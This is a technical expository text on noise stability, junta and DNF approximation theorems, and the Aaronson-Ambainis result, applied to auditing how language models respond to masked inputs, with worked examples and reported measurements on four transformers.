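Noise stability covers every mask, whereas soft stability covers only masks that contain the explanation. To measure noise stability, we draw a mask S uniformly at random and make a noisy copy S′, which keeps each part's setting (visible or hidden) with probability ρ and otherwise redraws it with a fair coin. The noise stability at correlation ρ is the average of f(S)·f(S′) over these pairs. For a yes/no decision coded ±1, this average equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs with different answers.

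At ρ = 0.9, the noise masks or unmasks about one in twenty parts of the input. The decision that is positive only when "never" and "fails" are both visible then differs between S and S′ in 4.9% of pairs, so its noise stability is 0.90.

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) propose noise stability as a measure of a model's simplicity. They studied four transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Two older theorems about yes/no functions, by Friedgut and by Bourgain, specify what kind of simplicity could follow from noise stability.

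### From stability to tail weight

A parity term over d parts changes sign between S and S′ when an odd number of those parts change. The product of its two values averages ρ^d, so

Stab = Σ ρ^|T| · F(T)², over all sets T.

Let W be the mean squared output and V the tail weight at degree k or more. Terms below degree k shrink by a factor of at most 1, and the others shrink to at most ρ^k of their weight. Therefore

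Stab ≤ (W − V) + ρ^k · V = W − (1 − ρ^k) · V.

If the stability is at least (1 − δ)·W, it follows that

V ≤ δ · W / (1 − ρ^k).

For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and k = 15, ρ^k is 0.206 and the limit is 0.01/(1 − 0.206), or about 0.013. Terms with 15 or more parts therefore carry at most about 1.3% of the mean squared output.

The appendix of *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* contains this derivation and shows that the tail is at most a fraction ε of the mean square once the degree k is at least log(1 − δ/ε)/log ρ. Lemma 1 in the main text writes the logarithm in base 1/ρ instead of ρ, which reverses its sign. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the correct threshold is 6.6, so the limit holds from degree 7. The printed threshold is −6.6, so the limit would apply even at degree 0, where the tail is the function's entire weight.

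Stability can also be high because a function is nearly constant. Setting k = 1 in the same example limits the non-constant terms to 0.01/0.1 = 10% of the mean square, so the constant term makes up at least 90%. A decision this stable gives the same answer on at least 97.4% of masks. A decision split evenly between its two answers can't have a stability above ρ.

It is more informative to subtract the mean output first. Every remaining term has at least one part, so the same argument gives

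V ≤ (ρ · variance − Stab) / (ρ − ρ^k),

where Stab is now the stability of the centred output. For the decision about "never" and "fails", the original formula limits the weight on the pair to 0.51. The centred formula gives 0.25, which is exactly right.

The argument works in only one direction, so low stability is not evidence against a short list of parity terms. For example, a single parity term over 14 parts has a list with one entry, but its stability is 0.9^14, or about 0.23.

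### Friedgut's junta theorem

Friedgut proved in 1998 that a decision with total influence I is ε-close, under uniform masks, to a junta on at most 2^O(I/ε) parts. The O stands for a constant factor in the exponent. For fixed I and ε, the limit doesn't depend on the number of parts in the input, so it is the same for a paragraph and a book.

O'Donnell gives a proof with explicit constants. Total influence I counts each term's weight once per part, so terms with more than k = I/ε parts have a total weight of at most ε, and we can ignore them.

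Next, let J be the set of parts whose influence is at least a small threshold τ. We want to ignore every term that contains a part outside J. Each part outside J has little influence, but there may be a million of them, so we need to show that the total contribution of these terms is small.

The proof uses hypercontractivity here, a family of inequalities that limit how much a low-degree function can concentrate its large values on a few inputs. Toggling a part with little influence almost never changes the decision, so the effect of toggling it is zero on nearly all masks. A function like this must have most of its weight on large sets. If we multiply the weight of each term containing part i by (1/3)^(|S|−1), where |S| is the number of parts in the term, the total is at most part i's influence raised to the power 3/2. For "never" in the two-word decision, the total is 1/4 + 1/12 = 0.33,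 and the limit is (1/2)^1.5 = 0.35.

The sum of these limits over all parts outside J is at most √τ · I. A term with at most k parts keeps more than 3^−k of its weight in this sum, so the small terms we want to ignore have a total weight of at most 3^k · √τ · I. Choosing τ = ε²/(I² · 9^k) makes this bound equal to ε.

The influences add up to I, so J has at most

I/τ = (I³/ε²) · 9^(I/ε)

parts. The terms we ignored weigh at most 2ε. If we give each setting of the parts in J its more common answer, the resulting junta disagrees with the decision on at most a fraction ε of masks.

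These constants are far too large for real inputs. For I = 2 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 10^22 parts, and a refinement that O'Donnell leaves as an exercise reduces it to about 7 × 10^13. An evenly split decision has a total influence of at least 1, so the explicit limit above exceeds 324 for every error below one half. The limit is therefore uninformative for any evenly split decision on 256 tokens.

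The theorem also requires masks that are close to uniform. Filmus and Minzer (2026) recall in *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* that it fails for p-biased masks with small p, where an OR over 1/p parts has low total influence.

### Why the number of parts is exponential

Better constants would help, but no proof can remove the exponential. The standard counterexample is the tribes function, a larger version of the ten pairs from the first section. It divides the parts into separate groups and outputs "yes" if at least one group is fully visible. With the right number of groups, "yes" and "no" are about equally common.

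| Parts in each group | Groups | Parts in total | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 177 | 1,416 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 2,838 | 34,056 | 8.3 |

A part matters only when the rest of its group is visible and no other group is complete, which is rare. Each step down the table adds about 2.8 to the total influence but multiplies the number of parts by at least 24. O'Donnell shows that the total influence is close to ln n when the number of parts, n, is large, so n grows exponentially with the total influence.

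All the parts have the same influence, so no small set can replace the others. With 177 groups, a surrogate that uses only 20 whole groups is still wrong on about 42% of masks, because one of the groups it omits is often complete. Minzer (2021) uses the same function in the lecture notes *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021* to show that Friedgut's theorem is tight.

The tribes function is an OR of 177 conjunctions with eight parts each. So a decision can be far from every small junta and still have a list of patterns that a patient auditor could read.

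### Bourgain's tail theorem

Bourgain's theorem suits noise stability better than Friedgut's does, because noise stability limits the tail weight and not the total influence. In the form Filmus and Minzer state, a decision whose tail weight at degree k or more is at most ε/√k is O(ε)-close to a junta on 2^O(k)/ε^O(1) parts, again under uniform masks.

Low total influence always leads to such a tail, because the tail weight at degree k is at most I/k, which equals ε/√k when k = (I/ε)². Bourgain's theorem therefore applies to every decision that Friedgut's covers, but gives a looser limit of 2^O(I²/ε²) on the number of parts.

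*Polynomial bounds for decoupling, with applications* (2015) recounts that the best version of the theorem came from studying inputs drawn from a bell curve instead of coin flips. A non-constant function on such inputs that takes only the values −1 and +1 has to jump somewhere, and low-degree polynomials fit jumps badly because they are smooth. *Invariance principle on the slice* (2015) quotes the resulting bound: the weight above degree k is at least a constant times the function's variance divided by √k.

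An invariance principle transfers this to masks. If no single part has much influence on the low-degree terms, their sum behaves almost the same with coin flips as with bell-curve inputs, so a decision without influential parts must have a similarly large tail. If a decision has a smaller tail than that, fixing its few influential parts in any way leaves a decision that has no influential parts and usually still has a small tail. The variance of this remaining decision must then be small, so its answer hardly changes. The influential parts therefore determine the answer on most masks.

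The factor √k is essentially the best possible. *On the Distribution of the Fourier Spectrum of Halfspaces* (2012) points out that a majority vote over all parts narrowly fails to meet the theorem's condition, yet is very far from any junta.

*AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) quotes another version of the junta theorem, by Kindler and Safra, in which the size of the junta depends only on k, however small the error ε. This version requires the tail weight to be below ε times a constant that depends on k.

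In the example with ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the tail weight at degree 15 is at most 0.0126, which meets Bourgain's condition with ε = 0.049. But the theorem as stated doesn't specify its constants, so it doesn't give the number required for a certificate. O'Donnell's explicit version of Friedgut's argument can also use a bound on the tail weight, but for a total influence of 1 or more, its upper limit on the number of parts here is over 10^17.

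### Measurements on four transformers

Haris and colleagues turned to noise stability because they found that language models depend on fewer tokens than total influence could explain. They ran GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma, all small or older models, on 256-token inputs. For each token they measured the geometric influence, the average absolute gradient of the output with respect to the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model). *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models* (2017) gives the matching junta theorem for continuous inputs.

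The paper reports that only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. It compares this with a bound of 1,024 tokens, which it attributes to Friedgut's theorem, and concludes that the bound is too loose to explain the models' behaviour.

The theorem is loose, but this comparison doesn't show that. The influences add up to the total, so no function can have more than ten tokens that each have at least a tenth of it. The figure of 1,024, which is four times the number of tokens in the input, is 2^10. It comes from 2^O(I/ε) if ε is a tenth of I and the unknown constant is 1.

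The influence is still strikingly concentrated. Five of the 256 tokens, each with at least a tenth of the total influence, together hold at least half of it. There can't be ten such tokens, because they would hold all the influence, and Haris and colleagues found that every token had some.

The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential. Haris and colleagues connect this to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of a model's attention regardless of their meaning. They usually occur at the start of a text. An auditor who finds the first token at the top of a list should therefore check whether its meaning matters or only its position.

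Haris and colleagues also compared two upper bounds on the tail weight at degree 15 or more:

| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from total influence |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

The stability bound is lower for all four models, by a factor of 2 for BERT and almost 10 for RoBERTa. The paper calls it the more accurate estimate, but both columns are upper limits, and the true tail weights could be much smaller than either. The caption describes the figures as percentages, so 0.02 could mean 2% or 0.02%. The bounds are also relative to the mean squared output, so a model whose output barely varies would get a low figure regardless of its patterns.

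In their training experiments, a transformer with random parameters had high noise stability. As it learned a sparse parity rule, which depends on two or three bits of the input, its stability fell towards the low stability of the rule. Stability began to fall before the model's error on new examples did. High stability can therefore mean that a model has not yet learned to use its input.

Haris and colleagues also added a reward for stability to the training objective. On a small text-prediction task, this cut the number of training steps needed to reach 70% accuracy from about 4,000 to 1,000. The model had four layers and a vocabulary of 500 words, so it isn't clear that large models would benefit.

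### Gaussian noise is not masking

None of these measurements used masks. The noise stability in the paper's theory starts with a vector X of random numbers from a bell curve and compares the outputs for X and for

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) · Z,

where Z is a fresh random vector. This moves every coordinate slightly, while a mask replaces a few tokens entirely and leaves the rest alone.

The expansion for Gaussian inputs also uses Hermite polynomials instead of parity terms, and their degree counts powers as well as coordinates. A term of degree 15 might involve 15 different tokens, or only the fifteenth power of one number in one token's embedding. Low degree still guarantees that each term involves few tokens, but a large tail could come from a complicated response to a single token.

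Gradients can also fail to show the effect of masking a word. Suppose the word "never" has pushed a classifier's output so far towards "negative" that moving the word's embedding slightly changes almost nothing. The gradient is then close to zero, yet hiding the word could reverse the answer. Conversely, an output can be sensitive to tiny changes in a word's embedding but stay about the same when the word is hidden.

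So the figures in the table don't bound the tail weight of any masked function. They make it plausible that the masked functions of these models are also fairly simple, but stability under masking must be measured separately. Haris and colleagues used a training reward that comes closer to masking, because computing it involves replacing randomly chosen tokens with random ones.

### Measuring mask stability with paired calls

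The measurement is simple and works for any model that an auditor can run:

1. Draw a uniform mask S.
2. Copy it to S′, and redraw each part's setting with probability 1 − ρ.
3. Run the model on both masks and multiply the two outputs.
4. Repeat with new pairs and average the products.

If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 2,952 pairs, or 5,904 model calls, are enough to estimate the stability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This is the same number as for a single Fourier coefficient. If the estimate for a yes/no decision is 0.95 at ρ = 0.9, then the true stability is at least 0.90, and terms with 15 or more parts have at most 12.6% of the weight. For a score, the auditor also has to estimate the mean squared output, but can use the same calls.

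Fewer calls are enough if the answers match in every pair. After 299 such pairs, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all pairs have different answers. The stability is then at least 0.98 and the tail weight at most 2.5%. But the same result implies that a constant answer would be wrong on at most 5.3% of masks, so the auditor may only have found that the decision hardly responds to masking.

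Total influence takes more pairs to estimate. The auditor can toggle one randomly chosen part in each pair and multiply the share of changed answers by n, but this also multiplies the sampling error by n. With 256 parts, estimating the total influence to within 1 takes 120,878 pairs.

A different kind of pair avoids the exponential constants. Suppose the auditor has already chosen a set J of ten tokens that seem to matter. They draw a random mask, redraw the settings of all tokens outside J to get a second mask, and compare the model's two answers. If the answers differ for a fraction d of such pairs, the decision is d-close to a junta on J. This is because, for any fixed setting of J, if a share q of the masks get the less common answer, the answers on two random masks with that setting differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at least q. So if 299 random pairs all match, the auditor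 can certify with 95% confidence that the ten tokens determine the decision on at least 99% of uniform masks.

### From few parts to a short list

Low sensitivity to noise or to toggling is therefore evidence that a yes/no decision is close to a junta. The inference can fail for a numerical score, such as a sum of 256 equal contributions, each from a different part of the input. No term in that sum involves more than one part, but the sum depends on every part equally.

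For realistic inputs, evidence for a small junta has to come from measurements such as the test above, because the theorems' bounds on junta size exceed the number of parts in the input. Even a small junta may not have a short list of patterns. Friedgut's argument leaves every subset of J with up to I/ε parts as a candidate. With I = 2 and ε = 0.1, a set J of 50 parts has about 10^14 such subsets.

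A decision that depends on only ten tokens can be too complicated for a short list. Suppose a coin toss sets the decision for each of the 1,024 ways to show or hide ten particular tokens. In a document of 1,000 tokens, the other 990 have no influence, and the total influence is about 5. But the weight is spread over all 1,024 parity terms, and the 50 largest typically capture less than a third of it. An auditor could still record the decision exactly in a table of 1,024 rows, using one model call per row.

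## Friedgut's DNF conjecture, proved in 2026: low sensitivity gives short conjunctions

Friedgut's junta theorem requires masks that hide about half of the input. An auditor may prefer masks that hide only a few parts, because the result resembles the real input, or masks that keep only a few, to see what those parts can do alone. Under such masks, a decision with low total influence can depend on thousands of parts. Friedgut conjectured in 1999 that monotone decisions of this kind can still be described simply, as an OR of short conjunctions, and mathematicians proved it in 2026.

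In work on these masks, a part's influence is usually the probability that the decision changes when the part's setting is redrawn from the mask distribution rather than toggled. Under uniform masks, this is half the probability for toggling, because half of all redraws leave the setting unchanged. K is an upper bound on the total influence of all parts.

### An OR that no small junta can replace

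Suppose an input has 100 parts, each mask keeps each part with probability p = 0.01, and the decision is "yes" if at least one part is visible. A mask hides everything with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so the answer is "yes" for the other 63.4% of masks.

Redrawing a part changes the decision only if the other 99 parts are hidden and the part's own setting changes. This happens with probability 2 · 0.01 · 0.99 · 0.99^99, or about 0.73%, so the total influence, summed over all 100 parts, is about 0.73.

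Suppose we predict the decision from only ten of the parts. If any of them is visible, the answer is "yes". On 90% of masks all ten are hidden, but at least one of the other 90 is still visible about 60% of the time, so the best guess is still "yes". Using the ten parts is therefore no better than always answering "yes", which is wrong on 36.6% of masks. The same is true of any 31 parts. We need 76 of the 100 parts to get the error down to 10%.

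With 10,000 parts and p = 0.0001, the total influence is still only 0.74, but approximating the decision with 10% error requires about 7,600 parts. Hatami (2010), in *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences*, uses this example to show that no fixed number of parts is enough as inputs get longer. Yet the decision is simply an OR of one-part conjunctions, so its width is 1.

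### From random graphs to the conjecture

Friedgut (1999), in *Sharp thresholds of graph properties, and the k-sat problem*, studied random graphs, in which each possible edge between n points is present with probability p. The edges correspond to the visible parts. He considered monotone properties, which adding an edge can never destroy. A formula by Margulis and Russo connects their total influence to how quickly they appear as p grows:

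total influence = 2p(1 − p) · (rate at which the probability of "yes" rises with p).

In the OR example the rate is about 37, and 2 · 0.01 · 0.99 · 37 is again 0.73.

Containing a triangle is one property that appears gradually. The triangle can be anywhere in the graph, but its three edges are enough to prove that it exists. Friedgut showed that every monotone graph property with low total influence is close to the property of containing at least one graph from a list of small graphs. The two properties are not always identical. For example, requiring a triangle and at least log n edges is different from requiring only a triangle, but the two almost never disagree on a random graph.

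His proof relies on symmetry, such as the fact that renaming a graph's points doesn't change whether it has a triangle. Swapping the words of a sentence can change the decision, so the theorem doesn't cover masked text. A decision is monotone if revealing a part never changes "yes" to "no". Friedgut conjectured that, even without symmetry, every monotone decision with total influence at most K is ε-close to a monotone DNF whose width depends only on K and ε, for p up to 1/2.

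Bourgain proved a weaker statement in an appendix to Friedgut's paper. He showed that when p is small, there is a small set of parts such that making all of them visible raises the probability of "yes" by a fixed amount. In the OR example, making any single part visible raises it from 63% to 100%. The statement is weaker because one such set doesn't describe the whole decision.

Hatami came closer by proving that every decision with low total influence is close to what he calls a pseudo-junta. This is a function that reads a limited number of parts on average, though which parts it reads can vary from mask to mask. The OR qualifies because it has to read only the visible parts, and on average just one part is visible. However, Hatami's approximation to a monotone decision may not be monotone itself, so it doesn't directly give an OR of conjunctions.

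### Decision lists

A decision list is a series of rules that we read from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Here is an invented example for the film review:

1. If "never" and "fails" are both visible, answer "positive".
2. Otherwise, if "never" is visible, answer "negative".
3. Otherwise, if "fails" is visible, answer "negative".
4. Otherwise, if "impress" is visible, answer "positive".
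5. Otherwise, answer "negative".

The width is 2, because the longest conjunction has two words. If only "never" and "impress" are visible, rule 2 gives "negative" and we don't reach rule 4. So revealing "never" when "impress" is already visible changes "positive" to "negative". No monotone DNF can do this, because it is the special case in which every rule answers "yes" and the default is "no".

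A decision list is harder to read than a DNF because the order of its rules matters. Any one conjunction in a DNF is enough for a "yes", but rule 2 above is false when "fails" is also visible. An auditor who copies one rule into a report has to include the exceptions that come before it.

Hatami's paper also gives an example in which the order of the rules is essential. The decision is "yes" if an even number of the 100 parts are visible. At p = 0.01 its total influence is 1.98. Most masks leave very few parts visible, so a short list of rules does well: answer "yes" if any two parts are visible, otherwise "no" if any one is, otherwise "yes". This list is wrong on 6.4% of masks, mainly those with three visible parts. Adding rules for sets of three and four parts reduces the error to 0.3%.

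### The theorems of 2026

Chenghua Liu and Boning Meng proved Friedgut's conjecture in *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*. They bound the width by exp(C(K + 1)²/ε²) for some constant C.

Filmus and Minzer then presented a sharper and more general theorem. For p ≤ 1/2 and K ≥ 1, any yes/no function with total influence at most K is ε-close to a decision list of width 2^O(K/ε), whose rules test only for visible parts. If the function is monotone, it is ε-close to a monotone DNF of that width. The width bound does not depend on p or on the number of parts.

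Filmus and Minzer show that the exponential can't be removed. Their example is a function that divides the input into 2^K groups of K parts and outputs "yes" if every group has at least one visible part. Under uniform masks its total influence is at most K, but every list of width 2^K/1,024 or less has an error above some fixed level. A list that could also test for hidden parts would need a width of only K, because the output is "no" whenever all K parts of a group are hidden.

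AI systems contributed to both papers. Liu and Meng credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with one of the main ideas in their proof. They used GPT-6 Astra to help complete a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Filmus and Minzer prompted ChatGPT 6 to improve Hatami's theorem with a newer inequality, and then to use the improved theorem to strengthen Liu and Meng's result. They report that ChatGPT 6 failed at first but succeeded "after some encouragement". While simplifying its proof, they realised that decision lists might be the right form for functions that aren't monotone, and ChatGPT 6 quickly confirmed this. They then rewrote the proofs for human readers, and the paper lists them as its communicators.

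### The proof in four steps

Filmus and Minzer start with the Fourier expansion, using parity terms rescaled for p-biased masks. As in the proof of Friedgut's junta theorem, they first drop the terms with more than d = K/ε parts, which have a total weight of at most ε/2 when "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as 0.

The second step looks for influential coalitions, which are sets of parts that matter jointly. For a pair of parts, we compute

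f(both visible) − f(only the first) − f(only the second) + f(neither),

with the rest of the input masked at random, and take the mean square. If the rest of the input were entirely hidden, this sum would be the pair's AND coefficient. A coalition counts as influential if the mean square is at least 2^(−20d), and we keep only the parity terms that are unions of influential coalitions.

Each part of the OR is an influential coalition by itself. Showing or hiding it changes the answer whenever the other 99 parts are hidden, so its mean square is about 0.37. Its influence under redrawing is only 0.73% because a redraw rarely makes it visible.

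The hard part is showing that the dropped terms have little weight. For uniform masks this follows from hypercontractivity, but the usual inequality is too weak when p is small. At p = 0.01, the rescaled parity term for one part is 9.95 when the part is visible and −0.10 when it is hidden. The term for a pair of parts is 99 when both are visible. Even a function of low degree can therefore take very large values on a few rare masks.

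Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *Hypercontractivity for global functions and sharp thresholds*, proved an inequality that works for small p if the function is "global", meaning that fixing a few parts doesn't change it much. The dropped terms can be grouped into global functions because each contains parts that belong to no influential coalition within the term.

The third step rewrites the remaining parity terms as ANDs. Let x be 1 if a part is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Apart from scaling, a parity term is a product of factors x − p. We replace each p with a random number y that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average of the product stays the same, but for a single draw, x − y is zero unless x and y differ. At p = 0.01, y is nearly always 0, so the product is usually a multiple of an AND, non-zero only when every part in the set is visible. Averaging over 2^d/ε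 draws is accurate enough.

There may be a huge number of these ANDs, but few hold on a typical mask. For example, the OR has 100 influential coalitions of one part each, and on average only one is visible. The expected number of ANDs that hold has an upper bound that depends on K and ε but not on p or n.

Finally, the approximation depends only on which ANDs hold, so we give each combination of ANDs a rule with the yes/no answer nearest to the approximation's value. We put larger combinations first, as in the example with even numbers, so that the first rule that applies corresponds to all the ANDs that hold. Combinations of too many ANDs rarely occur, so we can delete their rules, which limits the width. Some ANDs also require a part to be hidden, and the proof removes these requirements by splitting the rules further and ordering them by the number of visible parts.

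For a monotone decision we want a DNF, but the approximation may change from "yes" to "no" when a part is revealed. Liu and Meng repair this one part at a time. For each part, they change all such pairs of answers to "yes, yes" with probability 1 − p, and otherwise to "no, no". GPT-5.6 Sol suggested this random choice. It doesn't increase the expected error, because the mask with the part hidden has a share 1 − p of each pair's probability. If the correct answers are "no, no", the old error and the expected new error are both 1 − p. If they are "yes, yes", both are p. If they are "no, yes", the approximation was wrong on both masks and the repair always fixes one of them.

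### Few parts visible, or few parts hidden

When p is small, the rules describe how the network behaves when only a few parts of the input are visible. At p = 0.01, a typical mask of a 1,000-word document leaves about ten scattered words visible. A rule such as "if 'bankrupt' is visible, refuse" may be correct on such masks but fail on the full document, where many other words are visible.

If masks keep each part with probability 0.99, we can apply the theorem by swapping "visible" and "hidden". The rules then describe what happens when parts are missing. For a refused loan application, the list might be:

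1. If sentence 12 is hidden, approve.
2. Otherwise, if sentences 30 and 31 are both hidden, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

Nothing is hidden in the real application, so none of the earlier rules applies and the default gives the actual decision. The earlier rules show which deletions would reverse that decision. This is probably the more useful form for an auditor.

These masks also fix a problem with uniform masks, where a low error rate doesn't guarantee that the list is right about the real input. If an application has 100 sentences, 36.6% of the masks hide nothing, so any list with an error below 36.6% must be right about the real application. The mask that hides only one particular sentence has a probability of 0.37%, so a list with an error below 0.37% is also right about every single-sentence deletion, although the auditor could check those directly with 100 model calls.

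The swap is necessary. Liu and Meng consider a decision that is "yes" only if all the parts are visible. With 100 parts and a keep probability of 0.99, the total influence is again 0.73. A conjunction of five visible parts holds on 95% of masks, but the decision is "yes" on only 36.6%, so any DNF that contains a conjunction of five or fewer visible parts is wrong on at least 58% of masks. A list of width 1 over hidden parts is exact. It answers "no" if part 1 is hidden, "no" if part 2 is hidden, and so on, and otherwise "yes".

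Masks that hide very little can also make a list too simple. Suppose the earlier system, which refuses a loan if it finds any of nine red flags, is given an application with all nine. The decision changes only if a mask hides all nine, which happens with probability 10^−18. The single instruction "refuse" is almost always correct under these masks, but the auditor learns nothing from it about any of the flags.

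### Short rules, but possibly many of them

The theorem limits the length of each rule but not the number of rules. In the example with even numbers, the list with rules for up to two parts has 5,050 rules before the default, and the one for up to four parts has more than four million.

The OR example shows that K and ε alone don't limit the number of rules. A list with N rules of width w depends on at most N · w parts. With 10,000 parts and p = 0.0001, the list must depend on about 7,600 parts to keep the error to 10%, so it needs at least 7,600/w rules. As p shrinks and the input lengthens to match, this number grows without limit, while the total influence stays below 0.74.

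Lovett, Wu and Zhang (2019) proved in *Decision list compression by mild random restrictions* that, under uniform masks, any list of width w is ε-close to one with 2^O(w) rules, as long as ε is at least 2^−w. The shorter list keeps the rules that random masks trigger most often. For the OR of 100 parts, the first rule applies to half of uniform masks, the second to a quarter and the third to an eighth, so seven rules are enough for an error below 1%. At p = 0.01, however, the first rule applies to 1% of masks and the hundredth to 0.37%, so no small group of rules accounts for most of the masks that trigger a rule.

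Combining this limit with a width of 2^O(K/ε) gives a number of rules that is doubly exponential in K/ε. Keller and Lifshitz (2017), in *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's*, prove a similar bound for uniform masks under a stronger assumption. They require the total influence to be at most a small amount M above the minimum for a decision that is "yes" equally often. Their bound is 2^(2^O(M/ε)) conjunctions, which they show is the best possible apart from the constant in the exponent. If that constant were 1, the bound would be about 4.3 billion conjunctions at M/ε = 5.

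Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2017), in *Low degree almost Boolean functions are sparse juntas*, study sums of patterns, like the AND terms that Zhang's group extracts. They show that if almost all of a decision's weight is on terms with at most d parts, the decision is close to a sum of AND terms of that size, with coefficients from a fixed finite set, and only a limited number of the terms are active on a typical mask. The full list can still grow as a power of 1/p. The assumption is also restrictive, since they prove that when p is very small, such a decision gives the same answer on almost every mask.

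### What the limit on width is worth

A conjunction can't contain more parts than the input, so a width limit larger than n rules nothing out. With K = 2 and ε = 0.1, K/ε is 20, so if the unknown constant in the exponent were 1, the limit would be 2^20, or about a million parts, far more than an 8,000-word prompt has. The constants in Filmus and Minzer's proof are much larger and give a limit of about 2^28,000. Even with K = 1 and a constant of 1, the limit at ε = 0.1 is 1,024 parts, whereas the OR example has 100 parts and a true width of 1.

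The theorem also applies only to decisions, so an auditor has to choose a threshold for a score first. Thresholding can make a simple score look complicated. For example, a score that counts how many of 101 parts are visible has only single-part terms. But under uniform masks, the decision "more than half are visible" has a total influence of about 4, which at ε = 0.1 would allow a width of 2^40 if the constant were 1.

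There is also no practical method for finding the list. Liu and Meng leave open how many terms it contains and how much computation is needed to find it. An auditor who obtains a list in some other way can still test it on fresh masks.

The converse is more practical because it has no unknown constants. Filmus and Minzer show that a list of width w has total influence at most 2w for every p. Suppose the first rule that applies to a mask requires the parts in S to be visible. This rule still applies after hiding a visible part outside S, and no earlier rule starts to apply, so at most w visible parts can change the answer when hidden.

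If a list disagrees with the model on a fraction ε of masks, each part's influence on the list differs from its influence on the model by at most 2ε. The model's total influence is therefore at most 2w + 2nε. Suppose an auditor measures a total influence of 12 for an input with n = 100 parts at p = 0.1. For any list that is right on 99% of masks, ε = 0.01 and 12 ≤ 2w + 2, so the list must contain a rule with at least five parts.

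To estimate the total influence, the auditor hides each visible part of a random mask in turn and counts how often the decision changes. The estimate is the average count times 2(1 − p). With 100 parts and p = 0.1, this takes about 11 model calls per mask. The auditor should use the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval.

### A version that needs only the tail weight

Filmus and Minzer also extend Bourgain's tail theorem to p-biased masks. The condition is still that the weight at degree k or more is at most ε/√k. A decision that meets it is O(ε)-close to a decision list of width 2^O(k)/ε^O(1), rather than to a junta as in Bourgain's theorem. If the decision is monotone, it is O(ε)-close to a monotone DNF of that width.

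The second step of the earlier proof used the total influence, so it needs a different argument here. Filmus and Minzer first hide each part permanently with probability 1 − 2p and then use uniform masks on the rest, so each part is still visible with probability p. At p = 0.01, this hides about 98% of the parts permanently, and Bourgain's original theorem applies to the decision on the remaining 2%. They use the resulting juntas to show that the dropped parity terms still have little weight.

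An auditor can check the tail-weight condition by measuring noise stability, as for uniform masks, but with both the original mask and the redrawn settings drawn from the p-biased distribution. For the OR of 100 parts with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, the answers differ in 7.0% of pairs of masks. This limits the weight on terms with five or more parts to 0.038, so the condition holds with ε = 0.084. The true weight is only 0.0013. As with uniform masks, the theorem's constants are unspecified, so the auditor cannot turn the result into a specific number, here a width.

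## Probability outputs and the number of terms: one theorem proved, one conjecture open

The junta and DNF theorems concern yes/no decisions, but many models output a probability, which can depend on the input in ways a yes/no decision can't.

Nisan and Szegedy proved in the 1990s that a yes/no decision of degree d depends on at most d·2^(d−1) parts. If toggling a part ever changes the decision, the change is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d − 1, so it is non-zero on at least a fraction 2^−(d−1) of uniform masks. This fraction is the part's influence. The total influence is at most d because no term has more than d parts, so at most d·2^(d−1) parts can have this much influence. For degree 3, the limit is 12. Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks later proved a limit of 6.614·2^d, which is lower from degree 14 upwards.

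The number of parity terms is limited too. If we code the decision as ±1, every coefficient is a multiple of 2^(1−d), so every non-zero weight is at least 4^(1−d). The weights sum to 1, so there are at most 4^(d−1) terms, or 16 for degree 3.

Neither limit holds for probabilities. For example, the fraction of an input's 100 parts that are visible has degree 1 but depends on all 100.

### An influential part in every bounded polynomial

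However, the average of 100 parts has a standard deviation of only 0.05 under uniform masks. Rescaling it to vary more would take it below 0 or above 1 on some masks.

For degree 1, we can prove that some part matters. The output is a constant plus a coefficient a_i times the parity term for each part i. Because the output stays between 0 and 1, the absolute values of the a_i sum to at most 1/2. The variance is the sum of the a_i², which is at most the largest |a_i| times 1/2. So the largest influence, a_i², is at least 4 · variance². The average of 100 parts meets this bound exactly, since its variance is 0.0025 and each part has an influence of 0.000025.

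Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that something similar holds for every degree. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved that every polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 has a part with influence at least

c · variance^(5/2) / d^6.

If we measure influence as Fourier weight, c is about 0.00064. The number of parts doesn't appear in the formula.

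The original motivation was quantum computing, where the probability that an algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. The proof checker Lean accepted it.

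For a probability with degree 3 and variance 0.1, the theorem guarantees that some part of the input has an influence of at least about 3 × 10^−9. The influences always add up to at least the variance, so some part of an n-part input must have an influence of at least 0.1/n. The theorem improves on this only for inputs with more than about 36 million parts. Turturean mentions two improvements to the constant, which together would lower that threshold to about 4.5 million.

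### How the proof works

*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, with weaker exponents, that relies on fractional certificates. A fractional certificate for a mask S gives each part a weight of zero or more. For every other mask, the weights of the parts where it differs from S must add up to at least the change in the output. The certificate's size is its total weight.

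For example, a decision might be "yes" only when "never" and "fails" are both visible. When both are visible, hiding either one changes the answer, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total weight is 2. On the other three masks, a total weight of 1 is enough.

Agarwal and Ben-David showed earlier that a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 has a certificate of size at most a constant times d² at every mask. The proof uses the degree only in this step.

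The main new step is an inequality for decisions:

largest influence ≥ 4 · (average of 1/cost, counting only "yes" masks) · (average of 1/cost, counting only "no" masks).

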